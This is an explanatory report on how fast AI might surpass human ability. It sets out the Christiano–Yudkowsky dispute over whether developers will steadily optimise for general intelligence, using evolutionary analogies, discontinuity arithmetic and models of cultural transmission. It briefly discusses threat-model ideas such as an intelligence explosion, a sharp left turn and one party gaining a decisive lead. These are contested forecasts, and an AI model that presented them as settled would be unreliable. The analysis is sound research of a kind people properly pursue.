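# Will AI researchers recognise the value of general intelligence and optimise for it? What the answer implies for a fast takeoff

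## The question and why it bears on the speed of takeoff

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how suddenly it will overtake human ability. Some expect long, gradual progress, with each system a little more useful than the one before. Others expect AI to stay well short of people in the ways that matter most and then pass them all at once. Part of the disagreement is about whether the people who build AI will recognise the value of general intelligence and work towards it steadily, or spend long periods improving something else and reach it late.

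General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many tasks, including new ones. Someone who can cook a meal, fill in a tax return and pick up an unfamiliar card game in an evening has it. A pocket calculator has only a narrow skill, since it beats almost anyone at long division but can do nothing outside arithmetic. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with general intelligence at about the human level. Writers draw that line in different places, and *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no clear threshold of capability has any special significance. We can ask whether developers will pursue general intelligence without drawing a sharp line, because it comes in degrees and they can pursue or neglect it at any level.

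In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for steady AI progress, which he expects because developers will be selecting for useful systems all along. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects a sudden jump in capabilities. In *continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the safety researcher Richard Ngo found Christiano's case plausible but some way from convincing. He gave only a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo had not shown that developers were selecting for the wrong thing.

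### Three meanings of "fast"

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world become transformative. These changes can happen at different times, so the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI improves around and beyond the human level from how fast its impact on the world grows. For example, a laboratory might have an excellent medical system for a year before any hospital was allowed to use it.

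"Fast" is just as ambiguous, because writers use it to mean a short calendar time, a break from trend, or rapid growth in world output.

The simplest way to measure a takeoff's speed is by calendar time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, according to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts. On this scale a three-year takeoff is moderate, even though a legislature might have time to pass only one law during it.

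The speed of a takeoff is separate from whether it breaks from trend. Progress can accelerate gradually along its existing curve until it is extremely fast. It can also jump ahead of a slow trend and then slow down again for a decade, so a takeoff that includes a sharp break can still take a long time.

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output, the total value of goods and services produced, doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling arrives without a complete four-year doubling before it, the takeoff is fast. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

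Even the "slow" branch of this test involves fast growth by ordinary standards. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, while at 3 per cent a year, nearer to what the world is used to, a doubling takes about 23 years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how sudden this could feel. Suppose that AI can replace human workers completely and that its output triples every year. Counting human output as one unit, world output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing one unit to producing three, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only about 1 per cent as much as people, so the total was close to one unit. Output therefore roughly doubled over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. By Christiano's test this is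 a slow takeoff, even though AI's share of the economy rose from about 1 per cent to half in four years.

Kokotajlo applied the test to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. For every doubling that took *n* years, he looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than 4*n*. The two apparent exceptions were the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and, based on much thinner records, the one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, which appears to coincide with the start of farming. If those estimates are sound, a fast takeoff in the output sense would be the first such event in about five thousand years.

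### How to size a break in trend

A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts a measure far above its past trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement, a convention set out in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The arithmetic is simple, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) includes an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and it took five years to arrive:

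size of discontinuity = (gain ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed = (200 ÷ 2) − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts labels a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. The label still depends on a judgment about whether the past trend was a straight line or a curve already bending upwards, since an advance that looks large against a straight line can look ordinary against a curve.

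Computer chess is a small example. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and AI Impacts estimates from its records that the best rating jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. The same group's case study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, puts the jump at four years and dates it to 2008. It also attributes part of the jump to new hardware, because the association moved some programs to a faster machine at about the time that a stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, entered the list. The disagreement suggests that such estimates are imprecise, but both figures are below the ten-year mark.

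Whether a technology looks like a sudden jump can depend on the measure chosen. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. It found no clear progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence was weak.

General intelligence is hard to measure, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they want. A school uses exam marks as a proxy for understanding, but a pupil who crams can raise the mark without understanding much more. Chess was long a proxy in AI because some researchers took skill at the game as a sign of general intelligence. AI Impacts recounts that this association was one reason why the victory of IBM's machine Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 seemed so significant. Steady progress on a proxy need not mean steady progress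 in the quality it stands for. A jump on a measure that nobody was trying to improve is also weak evidence about measures that many people are working on. AI Impacts applies this caution to AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games with one method. It argues that even if AlphaZero broke the trend for playing many games with the same system, one would still want to know whether anyone had put effort into that measure before.

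### Two routes to a fast takeoff

AI could quickly surpass human ability in two different ways, and whether developers recognise the value of general intelligence and optimise for it bears directly on only one of them. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, treats the two separately.

One route to a fast takeoff is a jump in ability that does not depend on AI improving itself. This could happen if very few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one brings much of the remaining gain in ability. It could also happen if the last component is like a missing gear, without which the machine does nothing. The post's example is a computer emulation of a whole human brain, where 99 per cent of the work would presumably yield far less than 99 per cent of the ability.

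An overhang could make such a jump bigger. An overhang is unused potential, such as computing power, that builds up while a needed idea is missing and comes into use when somebody finds it. Similarly, a household that upgrades its internet line every year but keeps an old router gets several years of improvement at once when it replaces the router. In chess, IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997, but *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that the much later program Stockfish 8 would play at his level on a desktop processor available in 1994. The hardware was already adequate but lacked good enough algorithms, and the post estimates the resulting overhang at about ten years.

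The other route is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives conditions for an explosion through software. Further improvements must not become steeply harder to find, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that can't be sped up. In a hardware version, AI systems design better chips, which allow more AI systems to run and design still better chips. Neither version is strictly a discontinuity, as AI Impacts points out, because each step is only a little faster than the last. People living through an explosion might still find it hard to tell from a discontinuity.

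The post also summarises the public positions of three leading participants and of a generic sceptic:

| | Jump without self-improvement | Intelligence explosion | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Paul Christiano | No | Yes | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way |
| Robin Hanson, an economist | No | No | Doubling every few weeks or months |
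| Sceptic | No | No | Doubling over years or longer |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about whether AI capability will jump above its previous trend. That depends partly on what developers do. A jump could occur if developers overlook a simple route to general ability while computing power accumulates, and then discover it. If they instead pursue general ability at every stage, they use each gain as it becomes available, which leaves less for a single advance to release. Whether the feedback loop then runs away depends mostly on the conditions for an explosion, although a large enough jump could start the loop sooner.

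The speed of takeoff affects how to prepare. AI Impacts notes that a large discontinuity makes it more plausible that one party gains a decisive lead, or that a single deployment matters more than all the others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less effort should go into getting every technical detail right beforehand, and the more into the capacity to steer governments and companies as new technologies arrive. In 2020, however, Ngo expected that settling this particular dispute would change AI safety work relatively little, because even Christiano's smooth takeoff was much faster than any mainstream view.

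### The dispute in four steps

The dispute began with an analogy. Humans became far more capable than other apes in a short evolutionary time, and the hominid argument infers that AI could make a similar jump. Christiano's reply is that the human jump came from a change in what evolution selected for, and that AI development will not repeat such a change. Ngo named this reply the changing selection pressures argument, as the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument* records. Together, the analogy and the reply run as follows:

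1. Humans jumped: in a short evolutionary time they became vastly more successful than their nearest relatives.
2. Evolution was not selecting, for most of that history, for the abilities that made them jump.
3. AI developers will select for those abilities, or for usefulness that depends on them, throughout.
4. So AI need not jump, even though humans did.

The conclusion is modest. It takes away one reason to expect a discontinuity and leaves any other reasons standing.

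This report is about the third step. Ngo considers it a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. He holds that Christiano's argument fails if people are likely to spend a long time overlooking some simple way to make AI much more useful.

Shah did not accept that wording of the question. In his exchange with Ngo, he said the argument does not require developers to be clever or to find every simple improvement. Even if they were as poor at optimising as evolution, he would expect continuous progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by how useful they are. Ngo worried about long periods in which researchers look in the wrong direction while an overhang builds up. The third step can therefore fail if developers don't value general ability, or if they value it but search for it in the wrong place for years.

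## The argument from human evolution and Christiano's reply

Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Humans have since built cities, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, while chimpanzees still forage in forests. Yudkowsky treats this contrast as evidence about minds in general.

Step by step, the hominid argument runs as follows:

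1. Humans and chimpanzees parted only recently.
2. Humans now far exceed chimpanzees in science, technology and power over their surroundings.
3. The two species still have similar designs, because evolution changes genes slowly and had little time.
4. Some small changes in the design of a mind must therefore bring very large gains in ability.
5. AI developers are also searching among designs for minds, so they may come across such a change, and AI would then jump.

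Everyone in this dispute agrees that humans are far ahead of other species. AI Impacts argues that this lead suggests a sudden rise in the returns to intelligence, which may or may not have come from a sudden rise in intelligence. A species could become much more successful without its members becoming much cleverer, for instance by getting better at sharing knowledge.

The claim about similar designs also needs qualifying, because human brains are much bigger. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the human brain at around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the difference between the species to better ways of processing information. If a bigger brain had been enough, he argues, evolution would have taken a much shorter path from Australopithecus, an early hominid, to modern humans. Another version of the argument rests on size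 alone. If a larger brain made so much difference, running an AI system on more hardware might bring similarly large gains. AI Impacts doubts that this would cause a jump, because developers who can buy large gains with extra hardware have no reason to leave that until last.

Yudkowsky had made a related case by 2008. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a Believer and a Skeptic discuss whether newly evolved brains will change anything. The Believer expects brains to improve very fast once they start building on their own work. The Skeptic finds the handaxes that hominids have made so far much less impressive than the products of natural selection. The evidence up to that point favoured the Skeptic.

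In a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees to argue against the idea that a slightly worse AI will have only slightly less effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the technology in a human brain but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment. He sees the same pattern in engineering. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower.

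### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is generally easier to make a slightly worse version of something than to make the thing itself. He therefore expects somebody to build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds a full one, and he expects the slightly worse one to transform the world already. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since they resemble slightly worse humans in design but have not transformed the world. Christiano calls this the best argument for a fast takeoff, but replies that chimpanzees are of little use because evolution never selected them for usefulness.

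A chimpanzee has to find food, avoid predators, get on with its group and raise its young. Success at these tasks depends very little on being able to do science, design technology or accumulate knowledge over generations. Christiano thinks the small overlap is why evolution produced humans at all. But with so little selection for those abilities, it would not be surprising if some simple change to a chimpanzee made it much better at them. His essay, in a passage quoted in *continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives several reasons why evolution might not make such a change.

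Evolution favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants under present conditions, even if some other ability would help later generations far more. Engineers can spend years on a component before it becomes useful, but natural selection doesn't preserve a mutation that does nothing for its current carriers.

Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, while the benefits of human intelligence go largely to groups. Suppose that one member of a band of fifty finds a better way to dig for roots and teaches it to the other forty-nine, none of them close relatives. Each of them then raises 1 per cent more children, but the teacher raises 2 per cent fewer because of the time she spent teaching. Selection on individuals then works against teaching, even though the others together gain almost 25 times what she loses.

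What evolution selects for can also change. When an animal's body or surroundings change, a skill that hardly mattered can quickly become valuable. Christiano thinks evolution can easily go from ignoring an ability to selecting for it. He grants that something similar often happens while a single AI model is being trained, but he doesn't expect it in AI development as a whole, because developers as a community keep aiming at usefulness. He therefore expects abrupt changes mainly in features that nobody is trying to improve, as often happens in other technologies.

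Christiano also put the point in terms of probability, in a passage that appears in the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Suppose that a change in what evolution selected for would have produced the human jump even if intelligence had no special tendency to jump. The more plausible someone found this explanation beforehand, the less the human jump can tell them about intelligence. If they gave it a 50 per cent chance, they should have expected a jump at least half the time even without any such tendency. Seeing the jump can then at most double the odds that the tendency exists:

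greatest change in the odds = 1 ÷ prior probability of the other explanation = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

Someone who initially gave the tendency a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. If the same person had given Christiano's explanation only a 10 per cent chance, the odds could rise tenfold, to 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. So even on Christiano's own account, the human jump can be strong evidence of the tendency to someone who finds his explanation unlikely.

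AI Impacts similarly replies that evolution was selecting roughly for the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, it is quite unclear whether humans are further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of less refined animals. If some process had selected for human-like success instead, it would probably at some point have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans but somewhat less capable, such as poor engineers and halting speakers. AI Impacts concludes that, if Christiano is right, the chimpanzee is a bad model for an early general AI, because the AI would come from a process that selected for usefulness.

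### A toy example

Reasoning ability can jump without any unusual feature of intelligence. Suppose that full selection for reasoning always raises a population's reasoning by 1 point a period. For the first 100 periods, evolution selects for survival skill, which depends slightly on reasoning, so reasoning rises by 0.02 points a period and reaches 2 points. Conditions then change, evolution selects for reasoning itself, and reasoning rises by 1 point a period.

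A plot of reasoning alone would bend sharply at period 100, where progress becomes 50 times as fast. The next ten periods bring as much improvement as 500 periods at the old rate. Progress sped up because the target of selection changed, not because reasoning became easier to improve. A point of reasoning always took one period of full selection.

Invasive species are a rough parallel. When rabbits arrive in a country with few predators, their numbers can grow very quickly even though the rabbits have not changed. Ngo therefore treats the success of invasive species as a change in the objective rather than a leap in fitness within one environment.

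Now suppose that a breeder selects for reasoning from the start. On the same smooth path, reasoning rises by 1 point every period, with no bend. But suppose instead that reasoning is useful only once three abilities are present, perhaps a good memory, a talent for imitation and a grasp of grammar. The breeder obtains one every 40 periods. After 80 periods the animals have two of the three and still can't reason usefully. At period 120 they gain the third, and the full benefit arrives at once.

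| Reasoning at the end of | Period 50 | Period 100 | Period 110 | Period 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection for survival, then for reasoning after period 100 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| Selection for reasoning throughout, smooth path | 50 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Selection for reasoning throughout, three parts needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Direct selection still produces a jump in the last case, so Christiano's reply needs a second premise besides steady selection for the right thing. This premise is that no small improvement in design along the path to general intelligence brings a very large gain in performance.

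A capability that needs several parts can still improve gradually, because the parts themselves may improve gradually. Suppose there are three parts, the quality of each rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 periods, and performance is the product of the three qualities. Performance is then 12.5 per cent of its final level at period 50, 51 per cent at period 80 and 73 per cent at period 90. Progress is slow at first and fast later, but useful reasoning arrives well before the parts are perfect. This example illustrates Christiano's general argument. His opponents have to show that some necessary part of general intelligence does nothing until it is nearly complete, or that nobody will have a crude version of it until late.

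### Whether direct selection meets more cliffs

Selecting for intelligence directly might even make a jump more likely. Gradient descent, the usual way to train an AI model, repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings by a small amount in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. Evolution also proceeds by small steps, with selection favouring the variants that do best. A search that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement seems more likely to find a sudden rise in intelligence than one that moves less directly or selects for something else. If evolution produced such a rise while selecting for something else, people looking for one should find it more easily.

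The evidence from human evolution is also stronger because evolution works in small steps. Offspring differ only slightly from their parents, so if intelligence still rose rapidly, some small changes in design must have produced large gains. Engineers can make bigger changes, because someone who understands a problem can replace a whole component at once. AI might therefore improve suddenly where evolution had to improve gradually.

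The objection is much weaker if evolution began selecting for general intelligence only late. In that case intelligence mostly drifted until selection began, and the rapid progress afterwards could have been continuous, like the steady gain of 1 point a period in the toy example. Growth that looks sudden over geological time can still be gradual from one generation to the next. If an ability grew by 0.01 per cent each 25-year generation, no parent would notice the difference in a child, yet the ability would grow about 55-fold in a million years.

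The only part of the objection that still holds is that aiming at an ability does not guarantee steady progress towards it. Whether progress towards general AI will include a sudden jump depends on facts about intelligence, such as which abilities are still missing and whether any of them would make the rest possible. Human evolution is only weak evidence about either. The objection also assumes that developers will select for general intelligence rather than for a proxy, and whether they will is a separate question.

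### A physicist who learns algebra

Ngo sometimes describes the lack of culture in other animals as an evolutionary oversight, but Shah thinks this wording is misleading. Shah imagines himself training as a physicist. The work requires a good deal of mathematics, and he eventually takes up abstract algebra to help with his research on general relativity. He learns it much faster than a typical beginner would because of his practice in physics.

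A graph of his ability in algebra would stay flat for a long time and then rise suddenly, while a graph of his ability in physics would show no such jump. Shah argues that it would be odd to blame the sudden rise on an oversight in how he learned algebra, because he was not trying to learn algebra. His progress in algebra would have been smoother if he had set out to learn it first. Similarly, evolution was selecting for reproduction and not for culture.

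Ngo replied that the two descriptions are roughly equivalent. Because culture turned out to be enormously useful for reproduction, one can say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was doing a poor job of selecting for reproduction. Shah agreed that neither description is false but found the second unhelpful for prediction, since people are far better than evolution at working towards distant goals.

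Shah's example shows that a sudden rise in one ability need not come from anything special about that ability. But he learned the algebra quickly only because of the mathematics he already knew. An AI system could likewise acquire the prerequisites for some skill while its developers were measuring something else, and the skill might then appear suddenly. Shah would answer that physics, which he was trying to learn, represents usefulness in AI, and that his progress in physics was smooth throughout.

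A variant of the hominid argument compares humans with each other. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size but was vastly better at mathematics and technical work than most people. If small differences between human brains can matter so much, perhaps small differences between AI systems can too. Christiano's reply applies here, but with less force. Evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees, so a change in what evolution selected for can explain less of the gap between von Neumann and most people.

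### Yudkowsky's answer to the reply

In their discussion, Yudkowsky accepts part of Christiano's reply. He agrees that evolution selected neither humans nor chimpanzees for generality, so the growth of generality should look at least somewhat different when people are selecting for it. He also allows that gradient descent on large stacks of similar layers follows a smoother path than evolution did.

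He disagrees about why chimpanzees are nearly useless. He thinks it is because they lack general intelligence. Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that none of a species' ancestors ever encountered, so natural selection could not have trained an animal for each subject separately. Humans managed it because brains that evolved to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit rivals also worked on those subjects.

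This leads to his main claim, which is about the range of possible minds. He argues that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, so if humans acquired so many new abilities at once, some modest addition to a creature much like a chimpanzee must be able to produce them all. Such an addition is possible whether or not evolution was optimising for it, and AI researchers might come across something similar.

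Yudkowsky adds that Christiano's reply has an argument from ignorance at its core, because Christiano points out that the circumstances will be different and then assumes that progress is smooth by default. Yudkowsky wants an explicit account of how much ability each further investment in a mind adds, one that fits the history of hominids and still predicts gradual progress in AI.

That is a reasonable demand, but it applies to him as well. The number of genes that changed measures how much the genome changed, but doesn't show whether the changes were useful one at a time. A few hundred genes could have spread one after another over a hundred thousand generations, each with a modest effect, and a breeder selecting for generality might have found a useful gain at every stage. Or most of them might have done nothing for general thinking until the last few were in place. Yudkowsky holds that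 evolution did not pass through creatures that generalised 95 per cent as well as humans for 10 per cent of the effect. The human lead alone can't establish this, because we would also see it if evolution had started late on a smooth path.

### Why other animals lack advanced culture

A more direct test is to ask why the abilities that made humans successful did not appear in other animals. Ngo divides the skills behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, social skills, such as reading another's emotions, and cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the general and social skills but very poor at the cultural ones. No other animal has even a primitive language, although parrots are physically able to form words.

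In *continuing the takeoffs debate* he considers three explanations and gives very rough probabilities that each is the most important one.

| Explanation for the lack of culture | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture is not very useful to a species without near-human general and social skills | 40% | A jump is more likely |
| Evolution does not select for advanced culture directly in such a species | 45% | Christiano's reply is right |
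| Advanced culture is too complex for such a species to acquire | 15% | A jump is more likely |

The explanation that helps Christiano is the likeliest of the three, but the other two together receive 55 per cent.

Language shows why evolution might fail to select for culture. The first animal with a talent for speech gains nothing from it, because it has no listeners. Shah asked whether a monkey that acquired a little culture through a mutation would really have more children. Even when animals can communicate, speakers may deceive their listeners, and listeners who receive honest advice may give nothing in return.

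Ngo is not sure that these obstacles are large enough to explain why chimpanzees and other animals didn't evolve simple culture. They evolved many altruistic behaviours despite similar obstacles, and simple culture would have benefited them even more. Those behaviours may have started among close relatives, who share genes, and spread from there, as the biologist Kevin Laland has suggested language did. Ngo still gives the explanation substantial weight because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

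The idea that culture may be too complex is the hardest to assess. Human infants learn language with great skill, and if that skill had to build on earlier selection for general cognitive ability, chimpanzees may have been a long way from acquiring it. But the grammar that lets people put one clause inside another may reflect patterns of thought that existed before language, in which case it required less new mental machinery. If strong general skills do make culture much easier to acquire, AI could develop in a similar way, and an important skill might improve rapidly once its prerequisites were in place, even if developers had been trying to make useful systems all along.

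### How copying errors limit culture

The best evidence that culture becomes useful abruptly comes from work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. Ngo cites their finding that the value of culture rises steeply with the fidelity of transmission. The arithmetic behind the idea is short. Suppose that one individual invents a skill, that each holder passes it to one successor, and that each attempt at copying succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of individuals who ever hold the skill, including the inventor, is then:

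expected length of the chain = 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

With a fidelity of 90 per cent the expected chain has 10 members, and with 95 per cent it has 20. An increase from 50 to 55 per cent, also five percentage points, lengthens the chain only from 2 members to about 2.2. At 99 per cent the chain has 100 members, which leaves much more time for somebody to improve the skill before it dies out.

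A species whose memory and social skills were slowly improving might therefore benefit little from culture for a long time and then benefit a great deal. Culture may also become more valuable as groups grow. Ngo mentions the work of Robin Dunbar, who linked the growth of human brains to the demands of life in larger social groups. On either account, the usefulness of culture itself rises abruptly, so selecting for culture directly would not make the rise gradual.

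The calculation is limited because it deals with one skill at a time, and some skills are harder to teach than others. Building a house, for example, is harder to teach than catching a fish. Suppose that a simple skill has one step, a complex skill has ten, and a pupil must copy every step correctly. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the simple skill lasts for 10 holders on average and the complex one for only about 1.5. At 99 per cent, the figures are 100 and about 10.5. Because different skills become durable at different levels of fidelity, the total number of skills that a population can keep may rise gradually even though the durability of each skill rises sharply.

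Ngo accepted that this was a good point, but replied that fidelity probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others, as they are when culture accumulates. For example, people who keep forgetting how to make rope will struggle to develop boats that need it. How abruptly the benefits of culture appear then depends on how many later skills require a few early ones, so we can't determine it from the simple formula.

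### Breeding monkeys towards civilisation

Ngo suggests a thought experiment to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the path. He imagines breeding a population of monkeys, selecting those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until eventually they build one. He asks whether their progress would be much more continuous than human progress was, or about as abrupt. He starts with monkeys because evolution might already have made a sharp jump hard to avoid by the time it produced chimpanzees.

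Ngo expects Christiano to predict much smoother progress, but Ngo leans slightly towards progress about as abrupt as it was in human evolution. Shah agrees with the smoother prediction, at least if the breeders are allowed to reward early signs such as intelligence or culture.

That condition matters because none of the first monkeys would be visibly closer to a civilisation than any other, so breeders who waited for technology would have nothing to select on. They would need to know in advance that, say, accurate imitation eventually leads to engineering. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen an example of cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI developers do have humans as an example, but he points out that people still understand little about how human intelligence works.

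Nobody can run the full experiment, but a shorter version would also be informative. Ngo would count a change as simple if medium-strength selection could produce it in about 100,000 years, a small fraction of the time since humans and chimpanzees diverged. If animals became good at culture that quickly while their brains and social skills stayed much the same, then what evolution was selecting for would explain most of the human jump. The path itself would explain the jump if the animals made no progress until their other abilities improved.

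### Whether the human jump was a peculiarity of evolution

Humans gained much of their power without a new kind of brain. Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, dates the growth transitions brought by humans, farming and industry to about two million, 10,000 and 200 years ago. Farming and industry came too recently for much genetic change, so accumulated knowledge must explain most of the growth since farming began. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether humans succeeded because of much greater individual intelligence or much greater group intelligence, through innovations such as language.

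If the human lead came mostly from sharing knowledge, AI may have no comparable gain ahead of it. Yudkowsky considers the strongest form of this objection, which is that humans may have crossed one threshold that lets them talk to one another and another that lets them grasp abstractions such as algebra, and that everything since has come from combining the work of many people. Both would be one-time gains, already made. He replies that every invention is a one-time gain, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet inventions keep coming. He doubts that such a young species has already crossed all the important thresholds, especially since humans can't extend their minds onto new hardware or rewrite their own workings. He also thinks that individual ability matters a great deal, because no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output.

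The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly start to grow much faster than before. People who expect one often draw an analogy with human evolution. Evolution is slow, but it produced brains, which learn much faster, and human abilities then far outran anything evolution had built in. They expect gradient descent to likewise produce something inside an AI system that learns faster than gradient descent itself. Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the analogy fails because the jump in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

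One cause specific to animals is that genes carry almost none of what a parent has learned. An animal may learn for decades, but its young still begin nearly from nothing. Culture allowed more knowledge to pass between generations. Suppose that each generation learns one unit of knowledge and inherits a fraction *r* of what its parents knew. In the long run, its knowledge settles at 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) units, the same formula as for the chain of copies. A species that passes on nothing stays at 1 unit, while one that passes on 95 per cent reaches 20, even though its individuals learn no better.

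AI training never had this limitation. A new language model learns from text that people have accumulated over centuries, and its developers can also copy or extend an existing model without starting again. On this view, the human jump came from removing a defect that AI doesn't share. The argument would be weaker for an AI system that discarded most of what it learned on each job, because letting it keep more could bring a sudden gain.

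The reply to Pope is that we don't understand the role of culture well enough to rely on it this heavily. Culture did not begin with humans. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, and those that grow up without such learning reportedly fail to survive in the wild. If other apes already had some cultural learning, its existence alone can't explain why only humans went on to build cities. Something else must have changed, perhaps copying accuracy, individual intelligence or group size.

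The effects of better brains and better culture are also hard to separate. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop in which more know-how favoured bigger brains and better social learning, which in turn produced more know-how. If he is right, culture was one of the pressures that shaped the brain. A lineage in such a loop could speed up greatly without any single step being large.

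Even if culture explains most of the human jump, AI could jump for a different reason. Language models have access to most of the written knowledge that makes modern people capable, and they might suddenly get better at using it. Their performance has risen fairly steadily so far, which is evidence against this but doesn't rule out a sudden improvement later.

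## What optimising for general intelligence would require

Christiano's reply assumes that developers will select for the right thing throughout. The participants in the debate don't divide this premise up, so the following breakdown is original. For the premise to hold:

1. Developers notice that generality is valuable.
2. They put resources into it.
3. They have a measure that tracks it.
4. Their search can find the changes that improve it.

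Any failure delays general AI. It also sets up a later jump if an overhang, such as unused computing power, builds up during the delay and the failure then ends suddenly.

Developers who don't notice the value of generality build a separate system for every job. A software firm might sell one program that translates letters, another that summarises them and a third that drafts replies, without testing whether a single program could do all three. If the firm's existing computers could run such a program, the first person to try it could get a large gain at once. If general systems were still too expensive for anybody to run, overlooking their value would make little difference, and recognising it would not produce a sudden gain.

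Developers may also recognise the value of generality but not fund it. A small team usually makes slow but visible progress, so a lack of money mostly causes delay. A sudden decision to fund the work is riskier. In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagines an exciting result that leads a company's board to put $100 million into scaling up an AI system. If the company had spent $1 million on its last system and had been doubling its budget every year, that decision would bring between six and seven years of budget growth at once.

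Without a measure that tracks generality, developers keep whatever changes raise some other score, and general ability improves slowly or by accident. It may also improve unnoticed, so that steady progress looks sudden when someone first tests for it. If a school tests only spelling, for example, teachers won't notice a pupil teaching herself chemistry, and her first chemistry exam will surprise them.

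Finally, developers may want general ability, pay for it and measure it well, but still not find the change that improves it. This failure is the most likely to produce a jump, because the overhang can grow for years while they search.

### Generality, usefulness and benchmark skill

General intelligence, usefulness and high test scores are different targets, though the debate often treats them as one. A navigation app is very useful but can only plan routes. A bright trainee has plenty of general intelligence but is of little use to her employer on her first day. A program tuned for one exam may score well on it without being general or useful.

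In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, tried to define the quality that the trainee has and the app lacks. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills across a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from anything it has practised. Suppose two people who have never played cards each spend ten hours learning the same game. If one of them plays much better at the end, that is some evidence that she is more intelligent. It would not be evidence if she had practised for a thousand hours.

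High skill at a task is weak evidence of general intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a program or by giving the program more data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a good response to each of many situations in a video game. In a new situation, it uses the response for the most similar stored one. With enough entries, such a table could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would be useless in a different game.

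A machine can play chess well without general intelligence. This is easy to overlook because people aren't born knowing chess and must use general intelligence to learn to play it well. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the observation that AI systems have met several "grand challenges", including chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need.

Chollet argues that researchers take shortcuts just as training algorithms do. Once they settle on an objective, they use whatever satisfies it and neglect what it leaves out. Anyone who wants a general-purpose AI must therefore "optimize directly for flexibility and generality". To help with this, he designed ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which AI systems have since improved greatly.

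General intelligence may not be a single thing. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion of his definition, accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet offers the definition as a useful guide for research and expects other definitions to be valid in other contexts.

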